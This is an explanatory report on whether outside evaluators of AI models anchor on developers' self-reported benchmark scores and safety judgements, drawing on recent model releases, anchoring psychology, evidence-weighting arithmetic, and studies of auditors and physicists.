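# Do outside evaluations of AI models anchor on what developers claim?

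## What do AI developers report about their own models, and who uses it?

AI developers, the companies that train models, usually publish test results and safety judgements about a new model on the day they release it. Outside evaluators are other people or organisations that test the model or review the developer's evidence, such as government institutes, non-profit research groups and commercial testing firms. Most of them get access to a model later than its developer and know less about it. Journalists and policymakers use both sets of results, or whichever exists at the time. This raises the question of whether outside evaluators anchor on developers' claims, meaning that seeing a developer's numbers or claims first influences their judgement more than the value of those claims as evidence justifies. No published experiment appears to have measured anchoring among people who evaluate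 AI models, so the evidence comes mostly from related professions and from the record of particular releases.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected companies instead of the public. Anthropic published a score of 83.1% for the model on CyberGym, and that score was widely repeated. CyberGym is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, in which a model must reproduce known software vulnerabilities. The score is self-reported, since Anthropic both ran the test and published the result. A developer normally collects such results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model and sets out its test results, risks and safeguards (older and shorter versions are called "model cards"). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks".

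The trade press was the first to report the scores. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) charted the results from the system card. In its chart, Mythos Preview led on 17 of 18 benchmarks, and on CyberGym it beat the best competitor Anthropic had listed by 16 points. The magazine said that Anthropic had run the tests with its own software and that nobody had independently verified the figures.

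According to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own test results within six days of the announcement, and the British government sent an open letter to business leaders two days later. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on "capture the flag" exercises, where a model must find a hidden item inside a target computer system, and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network by itself. These results support the general claim that the model was unusually good at cyber tasks, but AISI's tests did not re-measure the 83.1% figure.

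In June, *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026), a banking policy paper from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, argued that the most advanced AI had "crossed a capability threshold" that changes the nature of cyber risk. It cited "Mythos's 83.1% pass rate" as the evidence, without the magazine's caveat beside it. The score may well be right, and an economist with no access to the model had few other numbers to use, but the argument relies on a figure that Anthropic produced.

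### How a benchmark becomes a score

Testing a model on a benchmark requires software, prompts and tools that connect it to the tasks. Together these are called the harness, or what many researchers call a scaffold. On a coding benchmark, the harness might give the model a terminal, pass back the output of each command and decide when to stop. Developers often build harnesses around their own models, while some outside testers deliberately use the same one for every model. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs all models through the same command-line harness on a benchmark of 731 public programming tasks. This makes the models easier to compare with each other, but a CAIS score and a developer's score on the same benchmark may differ even if neither side made an error.

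Elicitation is a tester's effort to get a model to show the most it can do. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the main methods: rewriting the prompts, adjusting settings such as how much randomness the model uses, training the model further on the relevant kind of task, getting round its safeguards, and building better scaffolding. AISI conceded in it that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach a model's ceiling. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. Tuning the prompts on the same tasks that later produce the score can make it look more able, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks apart.

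A more recent release shows how much the settings matter. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported results on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that tests whether a software patch is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Users can choose how much effort the model spends on a task. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at the setting called Xhigh. At Max, the highest setting, it scored lower than at Xhigh, and the average cost rose to $44.70 a task. At High, a task cost $6.72. Fable 5.2 therefore has several FrontierCode scores, depending on the setting, and Anthropic's comparison table led with the one from Xhigh.

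Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at Medium effort in the same table. Some of the eight-point gap between the two models may come from the settings, but the table doesn't show how much.

Artificial Analysis, a commercial testing firm, also scored Fable 5.2, but its result is hard to compare with Anthropic's 49.1% for coding. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model 65 points on the firm's own index, the highest of the 74 models ranked there. The index combines nine benchmarks, including FrontierCode 2.0, and the firm ran the model at its Max setting. Anthropic's figure comes from a single test at a different setting.

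One model name can refer to more than one version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out that Mythos Preview had an early internal version and a much stronger April version. Testers ran some benchmarks on the early one, so people who disagreed about how good "Mythos Preview" was at hacking were sometimes talking about different versions.

### Scores, threshold judgements and risk conclusions

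Test scores are only part of what a developer claims. Most leading developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that sets how dangerous a model's abilities may become before the company must add stronger safeguards. These levels are called capability thresholds, and laws can set them too. AISI describes them as specific, testable abilities that indicate potentially severe risk and should trigger action.

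Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, contains claims at all three levels. It reports scores and makes a threshold judgement about chemical and biological weapons under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but not CB-2, the level at which it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic also drew a conclusion about risk, now rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low".

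Of these, a score is the easiest for outsiders to check, because another tester can in principle rerun the same tasks on the same model. In practice, the tester needs access to the model and the settings used in the original test. Anthropic restricts Mythos models to approved organisations, and the safeguards on the public versions also hinder testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, and could not readily tell whether they were getting the full model or a lesser one under the same name. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked for the most basic settings in a large collection of published results and found at least one missing in 96.5% of cases.

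Outsiders can rerun some of the tests behind a threshold judgement, but the last step is somebody's opinion about what the results show overall. No percentage marks the point at which a model replaces a rare expert. AISI has said that, as a long-term goal, it would like to define in advance which results would count as crossing each threshold, which would make such judgements much easier to check. The Funcas paper has a similar problem. Its "capability threshold" rests on a CyberGym score of 83.1%, but that score cannot show that a model has crossed a threshold unless someone has first said what score counts as crossing it.

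The research group METR (2026), an outside evaluator, assessed the threshold question of whether Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. It thought full automation was unlikely, but was uncertain. METR had ordinary access to the model and ran its own task, in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. It also relied on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and on an interview with a researcher. The assessment is therefore partly an independent estimate, one that an evaluator reaches without using the developer's figure, and partly a review of what the developer told METR.

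Risk conclusions are even harder for outsiders to reproduce. Anthropic attributed its move from "very low" to "low" risk to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not to a benchmark result. To assess that change, an outsider would need information about the incidents, the company's monitoring and its internal use of the model, and Anthropic holds nearly all of that information. An outside evaluator can read the argument, ask for more evidence and disagree, but has no measurement of its own to compare with the company's conclusion.

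### The developer goes first

The developer has the model before anyone else does, so it tests first. It also picks the benchmarks, the harness, the effort setting and the rival models for comparison, and later evaluators start from those choices. Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had 15 rows of scores, and one of the two new models led on 13 of them. Several rows had no score for Gemini 4 Carbon. These choices need not be dishonest, and the table did include a business automation test that Carbon won.

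Journalists are the next to use developers' numbers, and they do so quickly. Franzen's story was online less than an hour after the announcement, when the developer's table was the main source of numbers available. Testing takes longer. AISI's *Early lessons* reports that even the institute's lightest automated tests take one to two weeks from start to finished report, and its most thorough ones take several weeks. It calls rigorous testing on tight timelines a key challenge, especially before release.

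Some outside evaluators start before the launch. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's public release. METR published them on launch day, after Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text, and they also appeared in Anthropic's system card. An evaluator may therefore form its view before seeing the developer's public score, though it may already have private information from the developer. Nearly everyone else sees the developer's score and the outside observations at the same time, in the developer's document.

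This order makes anchoring possible because people see the developer's number or verdict before they have formed their own. For example, a tester who gets 40% where the developer got 49% might spend a week looking for faults in the harness, but stop checking if the result is 49%. That behaviour could also be sensible, since the developer knows its model best and a low result often means a faulty setup. The order of events doesn't show which explanation is right. That would take a comparison with testers who had never seen the developer's figure.

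### What each audience needs

Outside evaluators need to know the settings a developer used to run a test. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations, and nearly all the technical evaluators among them asked whether they could rerun a test from what the developer had published. A score without its settings is nearly useless to them as a check, though they can still use it as a target.

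Journalists need figures they can compare and explain by a deadline. Franzen called the $6.72 cost per task probably the most useful number for business readers, and he also reported the mismatch in effort settings between Fable and Carbon. Other outlets reported only the headline figures. *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, from the technology policy observatory Digital Watch, gave a score of 93.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and attributed it to "Anthropic's published benchmarks".

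Policymakers mostly want to know what a result means for a decision. All the policy participants in the interviews by Reuel and colleagues wanted clear takeaways, because they had little time for technical detail, and wanted to know who had reported a result. In a letter that Rep. Latta's office (2026) published in May, 35 members of the US House of Representatives asked the National Cyber Director to plan for a flood of software vulnerabilities discovered by AI. The letter fits those preferences, as it contains no benchmark scores and names the source of its main evidence, which is that Mythos Preview had, "according to Anthropic", found thousands of serious and previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The footnotes for that claim lead to Anthropic's own pages. The members also asked for a government process to establish which flaws a model can reliably find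 and what each useful one costs to find, which would serve their purpose better than a pass rate.

Officials also have other sources. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on the institute's own research on more than 30 systems. In July, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published a bulletin on AI and cyber risk, *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026).

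### How much of the public record is self-reported?

Developers report less about their own models than launch-day coverage would suggest, at least by a simple count. Reuel and colleagues gathered 101,955 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The project's website, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, keeps developers' and outsiders' results in separate rows, so readers can see who reported what. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, usually an outsider. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, where a model uses tools to carry out work in many steps, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

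These shares probably understate the developers' influence. The researchers took much of their data from public leaderboards and open testing software, where one outsider can run hundreds of models that few people have heard of. Each of those results counts as much as the 83.1% result that appeared in a paper on banking risk. The collection also contains only benchmark results, so it doesn't cover threshold judgements or risk conclusions, where outsiders depend on the developer most.

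The more important finding seems to be that developers and outsiders rarely publish results for the same pair. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 pairs for which both had done so. If those are all the such pairs in the collection, they make up about 0.4% of it. For these 180 pairs, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields that another tester would need to repeat the run, and the developers filled in none.

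## What is anchoring, and when is it reasonable to lean on a developer's figure?

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10, and 45 in the group that started from 65. The wheel's number carried no information about the United Nations, so the two medians should have been about the same. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

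The anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there. An AI evaluator's first rough test run could similarly act as an anchor.

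Unlike a number from the wheel of fortune, a developer's score comes from a test the developer ran. An outside evaluator should therefore adjust their own estimate somewhat toward it, but it is hard to say by how much.

### Measuring the pull

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned the demonstration into a method of measurement. A calibration group first estimates each quantity without seeing an anchor. The researchers then take a low and a high anchor from the spread of those answers, at the 15th and 85th percentiles, and show them to new participants. The anchoring index compares the gap between the resulting estimates with the gap between the anchors:

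anchoring index = (median with high anchor − median with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index for the wheel of fortune is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. It would be 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

The index varies a good deal between questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset of more than 2,000 people, repeated the African question with anchors of 12 and 65 countries. The mean estimates were 26.4 and 48.2, which gives an index of about 0.41, using means instead of medians. For the height of the world's tallest redwood, anchors of 85 and 1,000 feet produced mean estimates of 165 and 839 feet, an index of about 0.74.

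*Fooling with facts* (2019) puts the average anchoring index at 0.49 in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study and 0.61 in its own large online experiment. The anchors in that experiment were factual hints, usually past values of the quantity being estimated, and the paper attributes the high index to their apparent relevance. But a past value is real evidence, so a sensible person would also move their estimate toward it. The index alone doesn't separate this reasonable adjustment from the rest of the movement.

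A developer usually publishes one score rather than a high one and a low one, so the suitable version of the index compares people who saw a single anchor with a control group who saw none. It divides the distance between the two groups' medians by the distance from the control group's median to the anchor. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* describes this version, but its study had no control group because people in the pre-survey found it too hard to estimate how common foodborne disease was without a hint. The researchers used an official figure in place of the control group's median, so their index mixes the effect of the anchor with people's ordinary ignorance of the subject. A study of AI evaluators could have the same problem, because evaluators who had not seen a famous model's launch scores would be hard to find.

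### Why a number affects a later estimate

Psychologists disagree about the cause of anchoring, and their explanations lead to different expectations about a relevant number from an expert source.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. In a later version of this account, people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack point out in *Anchoring effect* that people would then have no reason to move from an anchor that is already plausible. An evaluator who found a developer's figure of 80% believable would stay there, and one who found it too high would stop at the top of the believable range. More time to think should also weaken the effect, because people could keep adjusting.

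Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the prediction about time in four studies with 898 participants, and published their plans in advance. In one study, people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint of about half or twice the true length. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after high hints than after low ones, although the rivers were about equally long. Time pressure made no significant difference in any of the studies. In the river study, however, the hurried group did not report feeling more pressed than the others, even though they answered faster, so the test was weaker than the researchers intended.

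Mussweiler and colleagues prefer an explanation based on selective recall, which Röseler and colleagues consider falsified, partly because other researchers failed to replicate one of its key results. According to this explanation, people test whether the anchor could be the right answer by recalling facts that fit it, and those facts then come to mind most easily when they make their own estimate. In one of Mussweiler and colleagues' experiments, people compared the average price of a German car with either 20,000 or 40,000 marks. Those given the higher price were then quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", and those given the lower price were quicker to recognise words associated with cheap cars. Similarly, an evaluator who has read that a model scored 80% would recall the hard tasks it solved more readily than its failures. Expertise might offer little protection, since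 an expert has more supporting facts to recall.

A simpler possibility is that people assume a number was chosen to inform them, and so answer near it. This cannot explain the effect of a number from a wheel of fortune, but Mussweiler and colleagues accept that it may well explain the effect of clearly relevant numbers, such as the asking price of a house. A developer's score is also clearly relevant. If this explains why evaluators lean on it, doing so need not be an error, and the effect should grow with their trust in the developer and disappear if they learn that the score belongs to another model.

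The last explanation, scale distortion, is that anchors change how people use the answer scale without changing their beliefs. After someone has thought about 80, the number 50 may seem smaller than before, so they say "60" for a level of ability they would otherwise have called "50". If so, the source's expertise should make no difference. Scale distortion could affect an evaluator's rating of a model, but not the number of tasks an automated test counts as solved. *Anchoring without scale distortion* gives evidence against this explanation. Anchors still influenced estimates after twelve intervening questions about other values on the same scale, and the value people considered immediately before the estimate had little effect.

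*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, tested several of these predictions together. Less informative anchors had a weaker effect, as expected if people partly treat the number as a hint. People who felt they knew more about the subject showed less anchoring, which is some evidence against selective recall. Overall, the results best fitted adjustment and a "noise" account, in which uncertainty leaves people more open to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues also think adjustment is the most promising idea, though not in the form they tested.

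None of these experiments used a developer's score. Under most of the explanations, the effect should be strongest when an evaluator has to make an uncertain judgement, such as whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. On a benchmark, software counts the solved tasks, so anchoring could affect the score only through people's decisions about the run, such as whether to look for a fault and when to stop.

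### How large the effect is

Anchoring is much better established than its cause. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, pooled 2,601 measured effects. The 1,280 effects that compared a high anchor with a low one had an average Hedges' g of 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884).

Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the typical spread of answers within a group, with a small correction for sample size. If the answers follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means that a random person from the high-anchor group will give a higher answer than a random person from the low-anchor group about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if the anchor had no effect.

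The average effect stayed large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But individual effects varied far more than chance would produce, so the average poorly predicts the effect in a new setting. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it concerned a different dimension from the question, and when people saw it only incidentally. It was also smaller in studies that offered incentives or tried to counteract anchoring.

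The finding about random numbers matters for AI because developers' scores are not random. Maniadis's *Anchoring in economics* reports a similar pattern from 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods. The overall effect was moderate, and it was larger for non-random anchors and outside the laboratory. A developer's score might therefore influence people more than a wheel of fortune does. Some of the extra influence would be sensible, since people ought to respond more to informative numbers, but the averages don't show how much.

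The evidence that paying people reduces anchoring is less convincing. Tversky and Kahneman found that payment made no difference, Maniadis reports no discernible effect, and the effect was small or null in the experiment with 1,968 participants. The reduction in Schley and Weingarten's data may reflect other differences between the studies that paid people and those that did not. Evaluators may still anchor even if they badly want to be right.

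Waiting may not help much either. Mussweiler and colleagues describe a study in which anchoring was still present a week after people had considered the number. If the same holds for AI evaluations, a score from launch day could influence a test that begins several days later.

### How much weight the developer's figure deserves

Collins argues in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that anchoring is better understood as a shortcut that sometimes backfires. Someone pricing a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjust for the extra bedroom. An evaluator can use a developer's score in much the same way.

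Statistics provides a benchmark for how far to adjust from a developer's figure. Suppose two people measure the same quantity, neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The best estimate is an average that weights each measurement by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how far a result typically falls from the truth.

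Say that a developer reports a score of 80 with a standard deviation of 6, and an evaluator's own run gives 70 with a standard deviation of 3. The developer's precision is 1/36 and the evaluator's is 1/9, or 4/36. The developer's figure therefore gets one-fifth of the weight:

justified estimate = (0.2 × 80) + (0.8 × 70) = 72

An evaluator who settles on 76 has moved six points toward the developer's figure when the evidence justified two, which gives that figure a weight of 0.6 when 0.2 was justified. The single-anchor index gives the same values. If the control group's median is 70, a median of 76 gives an index of 0.6 and a median of 72 gives 0.2. When the developer's figure is informative, the index should be above zero, and in this example only the part above 0.2 would be anchoring.

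The answer depends heavily on the two standard deviations, which are often hard to know. If the evaluator's were 6 and the developer's 3, the justified estimate would be 78, and the evaluator who settled on 76 would have trusted the developer too little. If this developer's scores usually come out 5 points too high, the evaluator should first reduce 80 to 75, which lowers the combined estimate from 72 to 71 under the original standard deviations.

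Shared errors can change the result even more. If both sides use the same flawed tasks, their scores will tend to be wrong in the same direction. With the original standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best weight for the developer's figure is (9 − 9) / (36 + 9 − 18) = 0. The evaluator should then stay at 70, because the developer's less precise figure adds nothing to the evaluator's own.

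People can also give someone else's figure too little weight. In research on advice, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) define the "weight of advice" as the distance the person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice, which is the single-anchor index applied to one person. They say the average is commonly 0.2 to 0.3, whereas two equally good and independent sources would deserve 0.5 each. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, also say people's estimates would be more accurate if they gave advice more weight. An evaluator who has already measured 70 may therefore be more likely to give the developer's 80 too little weight than too much.

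Seeing advice before forming a judgement can push people away from it. In *Pushing away from representative advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) found that people who saw advice first adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended up close to it than those of people who judged first. The Association for Psychological Science's research summary, *Some Advice on Advice*, adds that people who judged first were more accurate and less influenced by bad advice, though both groups did better than people who received no advice. An evaluator who knows the developer's score might drift toward it or deliberately differ from it, and either would make the outside result less useful.

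### How one figure gets counted twice

Even an evaluator who weights everything correctly can mislead readers. Suppose the evaluator in the example publishes 72 and describes it as an independent result. A reader who also knows the developer's 80 combines the two with the same weights as before:

(0.2 × 80) + (0.8 × 72) = 73.6

The best estimate is still 72, since nobody has made a new measurement. The reader has counted the developer's score twice, once directly and once as part of the evaluator's 72, which raises its total weight from 0.2 to 0.36. Nobody reasoned badly, but the reader didn't know that the evaluator had measured 70. So even when an evaluator's trust in the developer is reasonable, its result is no longer independent unless it publishes the raw measurement. An evaluator who also thinks 72 is the best estimate can report that separately.

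Adding more evaluators doesn't solve the problem. If ten evaluators measure the model with unrelated errors, their raw results might average 70. If each then mixes in the developer's 80 at a weight of 0.2, the published results will average 72, and adding another hundred evaluators who do the same won't change that average. Their close agreement could also make the result more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman noted that overlap between sources of information "decreases accuracy even as it increases confidence".

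Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, studied a close parallel to outside evaluation. When people included their own estimate in a request for advice, averaging the opinions helped them less because the answers shared a source of error. According to OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of the journal that published the study, people included their estimate more often when they wanted to show capability and effort, and left it out when they wanted to avoid influencing the adviser. A developer that asks for an outside review may have both motives. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, also argue that people who have thought hard about a decision are more likely to share their conclusion when they ask for advice.

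### Other reasons for agreeing with a developer

An evaluator's published figure can end up close to the developer's without anchoring, because the evaluator may have decided to defer. For example, a tester who gets 70% might learn that the developer's engineers spent months on their harness, conclude that their own setup is at fault, and report the developer's 80% as the better number. The tester can explain that decision, and other people can dispute it.

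Some outsiders have no measurement of their own that the developer's number could influence. The Funcas paper on banking risk used Anthropic's own score for Mythos Preview, and lack of access is enough to explain that choice.

Financial dependence can change what an evaluator publishes without changing what it believes. A testing firm that hopes for another contract might measure 70%, believe that figure, and still describe it as "broadly consistent" with the developer's 80%.

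Two testers may also agree because they share a method. If an outside laboratory runs the developer's harness, and the harness marks some failed tasks as passed, the laboratory and the developer will both report inflated scores, even if nobody at the laboratory has seen the developer's result.

These causes need different remedies. Hiding the developer's score until the evaluator has finished would reduce anchoring, but it would not fix a faulty harness or reassure a firm worried about its next contract.

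### What would count as evidence of anchoring

The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly chose which working evaluators saw the developer's score. All of them would have the same model access, time, pay and harness, so these could not explain a difference between the groups. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), a randomised trial with reviewers of scientific papers, shows that researchers can study expert evaluation this way.

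The researchers would also have to work out how much weight the developer's figure deserved, for instance by repeating both sides' runs to see how much the results vary and checking for errors common to both. In the example above, if the median were 70 among evaluators who had not seen the developer's score, a median of 72 among those who had would be reasonable updating. A median of 76 would show that they gave the figure too much weight, though they might have done so deliberately because they trusted the developer too much.

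A third group could help separate anchoring from that kind of trust. Its members would see the same 80 but be told clearly that the number was random and unrelated to the model. They would have no reason to defer to it, so any movement toward 80 would be anchoring. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, similarly presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor.

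Evaluators' working records could also show what they do when they get a score of 70 and the developer has reported 80. If extra checks uncover real faults, the developer's figure has helped them. If they keep changing the settings until the score approaches 80, without finding a fault that justifies the changes, anchoring becomes a more likely explanation.

Published scores are much weaker evidence. Outside results could cluster around developers' results because of anchoring, a shared harness or accurate work on both sides. Stronger evidence would be an evaluator recording a score before the developer published its own, then revising it toward the developer's figure without giving a technical reason.

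## Do professionals who check other people's numbers anchor on them?

Researchers have studied financial auditors, physicists, scientists who rate papers, and judges, all of whom see a number before giving their own. Auditing is the closest parallel to AI evaluation, because a company's managers prepare its accounts and an outside firm that the company pays checks them. Some items in the accounts are estimates, such as the value of an investment that nobody trades, so the auditor cannot look up the right answer.

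### Auditors and management's estimates

An auditor can check the model and assumptions behind management's estimate, or build a separate estimate and compare the two. For *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 very experienced auditors and found that they overwhelmingly checked management's estimate rather than building their own. They confirmed its elements one at a time instead of analysing it as a whole. The interviewees described problems that fit this approach, with auditors failing to notice when an estimate conflicted with other company data or outside conditions, and relying too much on specialists to find and challenge the critical assumptions.

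Griffith and colleagues identify two root causes. Auditing standards and firms' policies emphasise verifying management's model, and firms split the relevant knowledge between auditors and valuation specialists. Checking a model piece by piece works well for accounts with little uncertainty, but firms extended this approach to complex estimates, where it probably works less well. The way regulators inspect audits reinforces this practice.

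All of this can happen without anchoring, because an auditor may have no estimate of their own to distort. Interviews also can't show how much a number changed anyone's judgment. But the auditor still depends on the party under review. Someone who reviews a developer's risk conclusion could become dependent in the same way, by confirming every step of the developer's argument and missing a danger it left out.

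An experiment gives more direct evidence of influence. *The effect of partition dependence on assessing accounting estimates* (Wolfe, Fitzgerald and Newton, 2017) studied how judgements change with the way someone divides up the possibilities. *Outside auditors should be wary of information provided by management, study shows* (Mccune, 2017) describes the design. Practising auditors estimated the expenses from a year-end fire at a fictional company. All of them saw the same range of possible total costs, but the company's own estimates differed between two groups. One group saw estimates clustered near management's preferred total, and the other saw estimates more representative of the full range. Auditors in the first group were more than twice as likely to approve management's preferred figure.

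Both groups knew the full range, so the clustering should have made little difference unless the auditors inferred from it which outcomes were likely. That would be a fair inference if the company had chosen its scenarios honestly, but not if it wanted approval for a low figure. A developer makes a similar choice when it picks the benchmarks and effort settings for a launch table, and its selection can favour one conclusion even if every score is correct.

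The researchers also asked auditors to rate the risk that a company's accounts contained a misstatement. When the options were low and high, 37% chose low, compared with 13% when the researchers added a moderate option. This is weaker evidence of bias, because "low" covers a narrower band when there are three options, so even a careful auditor would choose it less often.

Trust in a client can affect how auditors judge its evidence. In *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors' Scrutiny*, Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright gave 63 senior auditors a hypothetical client with an investment that had no market price. The client defended its discount rate (the rate that converts future income into a present value) by pointing to three other companies, but the one with the most aggressive rate had little in common with the investment. Some auditors read that the client's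 past estimates for other investments had needed no material adjustment, and others read that they had needed one.

Auditors who read that the client had a poor record planned to scrutinise it more closely, as auditing standards would lead them to do. But those who read about a good record rated the client's aggressive comparisons as more reasonable and chose a more aggressive discount rate themselves. They also rated a comparison company with very low similarity about as highly as one with low similarity, while the auditors who had read about a poor record distinguished between the two.

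Bhattacharjee and colleagues regard the effect on the ratings as a mistake, because each investment of this kind is different and needs its own assessment. Ten audit partners agreed that the client's record would not change their view of the comparisons, although they learned about it after giving their ratings. A good record is a sensible reason to trust information that an auditor can't check, but it shouldn't distort the auditor's judgment of how similar companies are, which the auditor can check. Similarly, a developer whose past scores held up deserves some trust on its next score, but its record is weak evidence that a new test measures what the developer claims.

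*Improving Auditors' Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management's Estimate Assumptions* (Austin, Hammersley and Ricci, 2019) reports that auditors also appear to dismiss contrary evidence because they start out preferring to support management's accounting. *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates* (Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can be changed, at least in an experiment. Auditors put into a "deliberative mindset" became better at identifying unreasonable estimates. They noticed more of the contradictory information scattered through the audit and made more use of it. Further analysis suggested that they were thinking differently, not just working harder.

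Making an independent estimate does not always protect auditors from management's influence. In *When Does Developing an Independent Estimate Reduce the Biasing Influence*, auditors who made their own estimate before hearing management's preference were still susceptible to that preference.

### Physicists and accepted values

The physicist Richard Feynman told a story about physicists anchoring on an earlier result, even though they could measure the quantity themselves and no company was paying them to confirm it. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using falling oil drops and got a value that was slightly too low. According to Feynman, later results rose a little at a time, because physicists looked hard for mistakes when their number was far above Millikan's and less hard when it was close.

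The published values fit this story poorly. *Measurements of the electron charge over time (2021)*, a post on a scientific programming website, tabulates them. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan reported 1.592 in 1913 and again in 1917, about 0.6% below the modern value of 1.602. Experiments using X-rays gave 1.5924 in 1928, 1.5988 in 1929 and 1.6031 in 1931, the last of which is above the modern value. An oil-drop experiment in 1936 gave 1.5850, lower than Millikan's figure. According to the post, only two experiments using other methods look tied to Millikan's value, and the error range of one of them includes the modern value.

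Much of the error in the oil-drop results can be explained more simply by Millikan's incorrect value for the viscosity of air (its resistance to flow), which affects how fast a drop falls. Anyone who used the same value would have got a similar error without seeing Millikan's answer, just as two AI testers can get similar errors from the same faulty harness. Feynman could still be right about what happened in the laboratories, because a table of published values doesn't include results that physicists threw away.

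The evidence from the speed of light is stronger. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, discusses a run of measurements that agreed with each other and were all too low:

| Year | Measurement | Speed (km/s) | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | ±6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | ±15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | ±10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | ±14 |
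| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | ±9 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | ±2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | ±0.25 |

The physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the early measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s in 1942. That is about 17 km/s below today's value, or about four times the stated uncertainty. Birge later counted eight results that six investigators had obtained by four completely different methods. The results agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. A common mistake could have pushed them all the same way, but four different methods were unlikely to share a mistake of the same size.

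In Birge's explanation, an investigator whose first results are far from the accepted value keeps looking for errors until a result comes close to it: "Then he stops!" A tester who looks for faults in a harness only when the score differs from the developer's would be doing the same. Even if every fault the investigator finds is real, the final result will lean toward the accepted value, because the investigator is less likely to find faults that pushed it in that direction.

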